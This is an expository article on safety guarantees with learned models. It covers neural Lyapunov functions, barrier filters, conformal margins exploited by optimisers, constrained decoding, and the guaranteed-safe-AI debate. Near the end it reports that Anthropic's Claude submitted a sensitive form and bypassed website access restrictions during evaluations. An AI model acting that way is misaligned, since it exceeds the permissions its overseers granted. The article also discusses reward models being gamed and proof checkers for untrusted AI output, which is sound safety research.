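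Suppose a network learns (x − ε/2)² instead. For x between −1 and 1, this differs from x² by at most about ε. But as x moves from ε/2 to 0, the learned function rises from 0 to ε²/4, so it can't be used to prove that the system approaches zero, however small ε is. The true V falls ever more slowly near the equilibrium, which leaves no margin for error there, just as there is none when a target lies on its limit. The learned function can still be used to prove that the system ends up close to zero, which may be enough in practice.

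A learned model of the system can fail in the same way. If the network learns dx/dt = −x + ε, the model comes to rest at ε instead of 0. Replacing the network's output f(x) with f(x) − f(0) puts an equilibrium exactly at 0. A designer can also build the Lyapunov function V as |g(x) − g(0)|², where g is a network that never gives two states the same output. This V is lowest at zero whatever the weights.

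Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, use both constructions. An earlier design also corrects the learned velocity f₀ with a projection so that V falls at a rate of at least αV:

f = f₀ − ∇V × max(0, ∇V·f₀ + αV)/|∇V|².

Harting and colleagues identify two problems with this formula. The slope ∇V is zero at the equilibrium, so the factor ∇V/|∇V|² grows without limit near it, and the equation of motion may no longer have a well-defined solution. The formula also forces the model to converge from every starting state, even if the real system doesn't.

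For example, a system with dx/dt = −x + x³ returns to zero only if it starts between −1 and 1. At x = 1 the system stands still, but with V = x² the formula forces the model to move towards zero at a speed of at least α/2, so the model can't be accurate there.

Harting and colleagues keep the part of f₀ that leaves V unchanged and replace the rest, so that V changes at the rate

dV/dt = −|∇V| × ω × (1 − V²),

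where ω is a learned function that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. V then falls wherever it is below 1, stays constant where it equals 1, and rises where it is above 1. The model therefore converges to the equilibrium from exactly those states where V is less than 1. This correction uses only the direction of ∇V, and with suitable conditions on how quickly f₀ and ω approach zero, it remains well behaved at the equilibrium.

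Harting and colleagues prove that this form can approximate any sufficiently smooth system with an exponentially stable equilibrium, which the system approaches exponentially fast from nearby. The approximation holds on any closed and bounded set that lies within the region from which the system converges and contains the equilibrium in its interior. They assume that the networks for V and ω can approximate every suitable function, but have not proved this for the networks they use.

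In tests on three systems with two state variables each, the learned region correctly classified 96.5% to 98.8% of starting states as converging or not. On a model of two connected power generators, 3.3% of the states it classified as converging did not converge in the true system. The guarantee is exact for the learned model but doesn't automatically apply to the system it imitates.

### When the road, the sensors or the brakes differ from the model

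Suppose rain reduces the vehicle's maximum braking from 5 to 3 m/s², but the filter still uses h = d − v²/10. The filter treats a vehicle 10 metres from the wall at 10 m/s as only just safe and requires it to brake at 5 m/s². The brakes can't do this, so the quadratic programme has no solution. Even with full braking, the vehicle hits the wall at about 6.3 m/s. A filter designed for 3 m/s² would keep the vehicle at least 16.7 metres away at that initial speed of 10 m/s, but would slow it unnecessarily on a dry road.

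*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions for checking in advance whether safety requirements and actuator limits can conflict. Its main results apply to linear systems whose safety limits are also linear.

A filter with a correct model can still fail if its measurements are wrong. If the vehicle is moving at 10 m/s but its sensor reads 9.5 m/s, the filter calculates a stopping distance of 9.0 metres instead of 10. It therefore accepts a distance of 9.1 metres, from which the vehicle can't stop in time. If the designer knows the sensor is never off by more than 0.5 m/s, adding 0.5 m/s to every reading restores the guarantee.

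Some systems have states that no sensor measures directly, so a program called an observer has to estimate them. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (Bae, Roh and Choi, 2025) trains an observer together with a function that bounds its error. A controller that tolerates errors of that size can then keep its own guarantee. The bound assumes the learned model is close enough to the real system, so the designer still needs to know how large the model's error is.

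The MPC methods also need limits on outside disturbances. Alsmeier and colleagues included a random disturbance of up to 0.001 per step in their reactor design, and a larger disturbance could invalidate the proof. Hose and colleagues assume that the simulation matches the real system and leave model errors to future work.

In *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2019) designed their MPC to account for both kinds of error and tested it on a real KUKA LBR4+ robot arm, which had to follow a moving target while avoiding obstacles and staying within its limits. A network that imitated the MPC was about a hundred times faster and also controlled the arm successfully, but the researchers left a statistical guarantee for the robot experiments to future work.

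Lunardi and colleagues also tested one of their controllers on a real six-joint Z1 arm. The planner did not receive the arm's measured state in real time. The experiment therefore showed that the arm could carry out the planned motions, but not how the planner would respond to an unexpected push.

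## What if the constraint is itself learned or cannot be written down?

Projection, verification and run-time filters all need a constraint that a computer can check. Sometimes nobody has one, because the limit depends on a process that only a slow simulation can predict or because the rule is as vague as "do no harm".

### Cheap decisions and lenient surrogates

When engineers have no formula for a constraint, they can train a surrogate and give it to an optimiser. Suppose hot weather lowers generator A's limit, and a network estimates the new limit from past data. On a day when the true limit is 95 MW, an estimate of 93 MW wastes 2 MW of cheap power. With an estimate of 97 MW, the cheapest schedule runs A at 97 MW whenever demand is high enough, which overloads it by 2 MW.

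Errors can do more damage when there are many power stations. If the network overestimates one station's limit and underestimates another's, the cheapest plan moves output to the first station. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, warn that optimisers systematically look for extreme points and so exploit even small errors in a learned constraint.

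Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, construct a simple example. A decision consists of two numbers, u and v, each between 0 and 1. The true constraint and its surrogate are

true: u + v − 1 ≤ 0, surrogate: v − 1 ≤ 0.

The surrogate omits u, so it is too loose by exactly u. It accepts the whole square, but the true constraint allows only the half below the diagonal.

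The optimiser minimises βu − v, where β varies from one problem to the next. Increasing v lowers the objective, so the optimiser sets v = 1. If β is positive, it also sets u = 0, and the point (0, 1) just satisfies the true constraint. If β is negative, it sets u = 1, and the point (1, 1) violates the constraint by 1, which is the surrogate's largest error anywhere in the square.

### Why a margin that covers 90% of inputs can fail

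A safety margin could make up for the surrogate's errors. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing one from data that the model has not seen in training. For 90% coverage, an engineer could do the following:

1. Draw 99 decisions at random and calculate the true value of the constraint for each.
2. Subtract the surrogate's value from each true value to get 99 errors.
3. Sort the errors and use the 90th smallest as the margin.

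The true value for a new random decision is then at most the surrogate's value plus the margin, with at least 90% probability. This holds for any model and any distribution of decisions, as long as the new decision and the 99 others are exchangeable, meaning their order doesn't affect their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

In the unit square, the error is u, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so a margin of about 0.9 covers the 90% of decisions with u ≤ 0.9. The surrogate constraint becomes v − 1 + 0.9 ≤ 0, or v ≤ 0.1. But when β is negative, the optimiser returns (1, 0.1), which breaks the true constraint by 0.1. If β is negative in 70% of problems, 70% of the returned decisions break the constraint. Raising the coverage to 99% shrinks the violation to about 0.01, but 70% of the returned decisions still break it.

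Thind and colleagues also tested the margin on three simulated systems, with 1,000 cost functions for each. The table shows how often the optimiser's decision broke the true constraint.

| System | Constraint | No margin | 90% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | Minimum benzene output | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Williams–Otto chemical plant | Minimum product flow | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Hanoi water network | Minimum pressure at every junction | 50.7% | 48.5% |

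The margin covered 89–94% of random inputs in these tests but barely changed the number of violations. In a second study of the reactor and the plant, a margin designed for 90% coverage covered less than 90% of the returned decisions in 26 of 30 runs, and only 17% in the worst run.

Closeness to the boundary alone does not explain this. Thind and colleagues compared the returned decisions with random points equally close to the boundary, and in almost every run the margin's coverage was 12 to 70 percentage points lower for the returned decisions. When they added a strong penalty that pulled the optimiser towards a safe interior point, coverage rose to 100% in 28 of the 30 runs. Increasing the nominal coverage to 99% protected the returned decisions for one type of surrogate but made their objective values 20–26% worse, and it was still not enough for a neural network.

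C-MICL, a method by Ovalle and colleagues, makes the margin larger where a second model predicts larger errors. They prove that a decision accepted by their constraint is truly feasible with a chosen probability. The proof assumes that the margin is equally likely to cover a truly feasible decision whether or not that decision passes the stricter constraint. They report that their experiments consistently reached the chosen probability. Thind and colleagues object that such guarantees apply to random points and not to the point an optimiser picks. In their tests, C-MICL's decisions broke the constraint in 33% of cases for the reactor, 34% for the plant and 44% for the water network.

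When the learned constraint is active, the returned decision lies exactly on the boundary of the accepted set. Thind and colleagues prove that, if the errors have a continuous distribution, a random calibration point almost never lands on that boundary. No weighting of the calibration points can therefore reproduce the distribution of returned decisions. This rules out a common remedy for a mismatch between calibration data and real use, which is to give more weight to the calibration points that are likelier in use.

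### Calibrating on the returned decisions

Thind and colleagues instead measure how often the optimiser's own decisions fail. Their method needs a sample of the cost functions that the system will face in use, and a simulator that can check the true constraint for each decision before deployment. It has three stages, each with new cost functions:

1. Adjust several candidate margins until they all cost about the same.
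2. Solve 300 problems with each candidate, check the decisions in the simulator and keep the candidate with the fewest violations.
3. Solve 300 further problems with that margin, and certify it if at most 19 decisions break the constraint.

The researchers wanted a violation rate of at most 12%. They used a stricter cut-off of 19 in 300, or 6.3%, because they tested 40 margins and each bad one could pass by luck. With this cut-off, the probability that any certified margin has a true violation rate above 12% is at most 5%. The guarantee holds for any surrogate and any distribution of cost functions, provided the test problems come from the same distribution as the real ones.

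The researchers checked 30 of the margins on new problems. The 22 certified ones had violation rates of at most 5%, while the eight rejected ones had rates between 13% and 20%.

A separate comparison used a more flexible margin, fitted to the errors at returned decisions and adjusted to give up as much objective value as C-MICL. This margin reduced the violation rate to 7% for the reactor, 8% for the plant and 10% for the water network. Extra data explains only part of this improvement. With the same additional points, C-MICL's violation rate fell to 12% for the reactor but only to 43% for the water network. Two simpler methods did slightly better than the new margin on the water network, where the surrogate was already very accurate.

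The certificate applies to one solver and one mixture of problems. If electricity prices change and the optimiser starts to return solutions from a different part of the feasible set, the old test is no longer valid. The 12% is also an average over five families of cost functions, so the rate within one family could be higher.

A violation rate of 12% would be far too high for many safety limits, and lower targets need more checks. To certify with 95% confidence that a single margin keeps the rate below 1%, an engineer needs 299 decisions without a violation. A target of 0.1% takes about 3,000. Choosing and certifying one margin already took 1,800 simulator runs.

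### Every text has some probability

For a language model, the constraint may be a list of texts it must never produce. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a network scores every token in its vocabulary, softmax turns the scores into positive probabilities, and a program uses these to draw the next token. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so, apart from rounding, every text has a positive probability, including those on the list.

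A model can therefore be arbitrarily close to one that never produces forbidden text and still produce some. Suppose the trained model's probability of giving a forbidden reply is within one millionth of the ideal value of zero for every prompt. A service that answers 10 million prompts a day could still give ten forbidden replies a day. The ideal model lies on the boundary because a probability cannot be lower than zero, just as the cheapest schedule lies on the boundary when it turns generator B off.

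If the error averages one millionth over prompts, the model could still give a forbidden reply every time to one prompt in a million. Someone who wants such a reply can search for that prompt, so the average may be a poor guide to how often the model fails in practice. Many programs discard unlikely tokens before sampling one, but they do this whether or not the rules forbid those tokens.

### Forcing a valid format

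Constrained decoding gives forbidden tokens a probability of exactly zero. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes how a parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that a formal grammar allows next. The program then removes the others and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

Suppose a control-room program asks a model whether a power line is overloaded and accepts only "yes" or "no". The model gives "yes" a probability of 20%, "no" 10% and "perhaps" 70%. Removing "perhaps" raises "yes" to 67% and "no" to 33%. The reply is always in the right format, but it may be false and no longer shows how uncertain the model was.

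The same method can enforce some numerical limits. If a model writes a schedule for the two generators, the program can allow only numbers from L to U for A and then only d − A for B. This makes the constraint hard, as projection layers do for numerical outputs. It guarantees that the schedule is permitted for a demand of d, but not that it is the cheapest or that d is the real demand.

Removing tokens can also distort the probabilities of the valid texts. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model writes strings of five binary digits, all equally likely. The grammar accepts all 16 strings that start with 1, but only 00000 among those that start with 0. Each of the 17 valid strings should have a probability of 1/17. With constrained decoding, the first digit is 0 half the time, because the grammar allows both digits there. The program then forces the remaining digits to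 be 0, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2 and each of the other valid strings has a probability of 1/32.

The exact correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model would finish the text validly after it. That chance is 1/16 if the first digit is 0 and 1 if it is 1, so the two digits should have probabilities in the ratio 1 to 16, which gives 00000 its correct probability of 1/17. *GrammarRL* (2026) notes that calculating these chances is generally impractical for a real language model. A program could let the model write freely and discard every invalid text. This gives the right probabilities and takes about two attempts per valid string here, but it could take millions if valid texts are rare.

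According to *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), Park and colleagues (not the group that studied minimum width) proposed grammar-aligned decoding, which approaches the correct probabilities in the limit. *AdapTrack* (2025) has the same goal, which it defines as keeping the ratio between the probabilities of any two valid texts the same as it is without the constraint. In the binary example, ordinary constrained decoding makes 00000 sixteen times as likely as 10000, although the model assigns them equal probability.

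*GrammarRL* changes the model instead, by keeping the grammar active during reinforcement learning and rewarding complete texts. The model can then learn which valid beginnings lead to good endings. Constraints can help weaker models more. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, constraints that matched the programming task well helped a 2-billion-parameter model more than a 32-billion-parameter one.

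### Harm has no agreed grammar

No program can check whether a text is harmless the way a parser checks its format. The feasible set C(x) should depend only on the input x, but harm also depends on who reads the reply and what they do with it. For example, the right dose of a medicine for an adult may be dangerous for a child, and the model may not know who will take it.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. A robust definition of harmful advice would need a detailed model of the world to predict the advice's effects. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. Misinformation is similarly hard to define because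 a true statement or a genuine photograph can mislead out of context, as Dickson points out in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*.

Developers can use a measurable proxy, such as a second network's score for how harmful each reply is. This brings back the problem with learned constraints. If training rewards replies for low scores, it may favour harmful replies that the second network wrongly scores as harmless. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

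Developers train language models to avoid harmful replies with examples and feedback. Like a penalty, this training makes violations less likely but doesn't guarantee that any particular reply will be harmless. Withholding a permission is more like a hard constraint. A model with no internet connection can't submit a form on a website, whatever text it produces. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's model Claude submitted a sensitive form or bypassed access restrictions on real websites, with minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

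A permission restricts a program's actions but not their consequences, and withholding it also prevents useful work. One reader explains in a comment on Dickson's article why it is hard to find a rule between granting and withholding permission. One could conceivably prove that a program does nothing to other computers. But if the program may send ordinary requests, a proof that they never trigger an unknown bug in a distant server would have to cover every system they might reach.

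### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to write down as much of the problem as possible. They use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for systems with three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

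For the vehicle approaching a wall, the world model contains the equations of motion and the strength of the brakes. The specification forbids hitting the wall, and the proof shows that the braking filter prevents a collision.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't provide such assurance. They write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, provided that conditions stay the same. That estimate is optimistic, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of passing the test. At 95% confidence, the test establishes only that the rate is below about three failures per million miles. Conditions may also change, for instance if other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars.

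A proof depends on its world model in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1%, this bound is 99% for 10 steps but 37% for 1,000.

But the model doesn't have to be exact. Ammann explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that it can allow for a range of possibilities, as long as reality always falls within that range. For example, a model of the vehicle could assume only that the brakes provide at least 3 m/s² of deceleration. A proof based on this model would hold on both wet and dry roads, but the vehicle would brake earlier than necessary on dry ones.

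### What critics say the proofs would miss

Dickson objects that mathematical proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. He cites the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in it, but this verification did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

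Dickson also considers the most serious threats too complex to model. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, he argues, researchers would have to simulate a human body of about 36 trillion cells over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann replies that a cautious check could test only whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. Such a check would also reject some useful gene therapies. It would not cover every way a DNA sequence can cause harm, so Ammann's reply answers only part of Dickson's objection.

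In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) also argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for current verification tools. He thinks the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent that time studying the threats directly, although he supports formal verification as one method among several.

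The network's size matters less if the verifier checks each output instead of the whole network, as Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows. Steve Omohundro, one of their co-authors, describes this arrangement in the discussion of Dickson's article. An untrusted AI system produces a design and a proof that the design meets the specification, and a small trusted program checks the proof. The check doesn't depend on how the AI system works.

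Checking outputs does not make the world model more accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. Ammann adds that a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup controller when they disagree. This helps only if the disagreement appears early enough for the backup to work.

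The two sides largely agree about chatbots. Ammann does not consider the approach promising for them, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. She recommends it for areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

### From proofs to specifications

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024, in a programme that Dalrymple initially led. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design, but notes that world models with formal guarantees remain difficult to build.

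The programme had planned to train specialised AI systems to write models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that it cancelled that part because general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme turned to tools that such models could use. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for systems such as power grids and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet.

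Ammann now directs the programme. In May 2026, she wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme had redirected the £18 million intended for training towards developing these tools. The original plan also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". She considered timely international agreement on this less likely than before, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

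An earlier US programme, HACMS, used formally verified components in real systems, including a helicopter, and the components withstood sustained attempts to break in. The proofs took a great deal of expert work, which AI could now reduce. The desired behaviour of such software is easier to define than harmlessness in a conversation. For example, a specification can require that a program never reveals a secret key.

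Dickson had predicted that AI would help more with proofs than with models and specifications. Ammann raises the same difficulty in her plan for the programme, writing that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. The programme is therefore also developing tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification.
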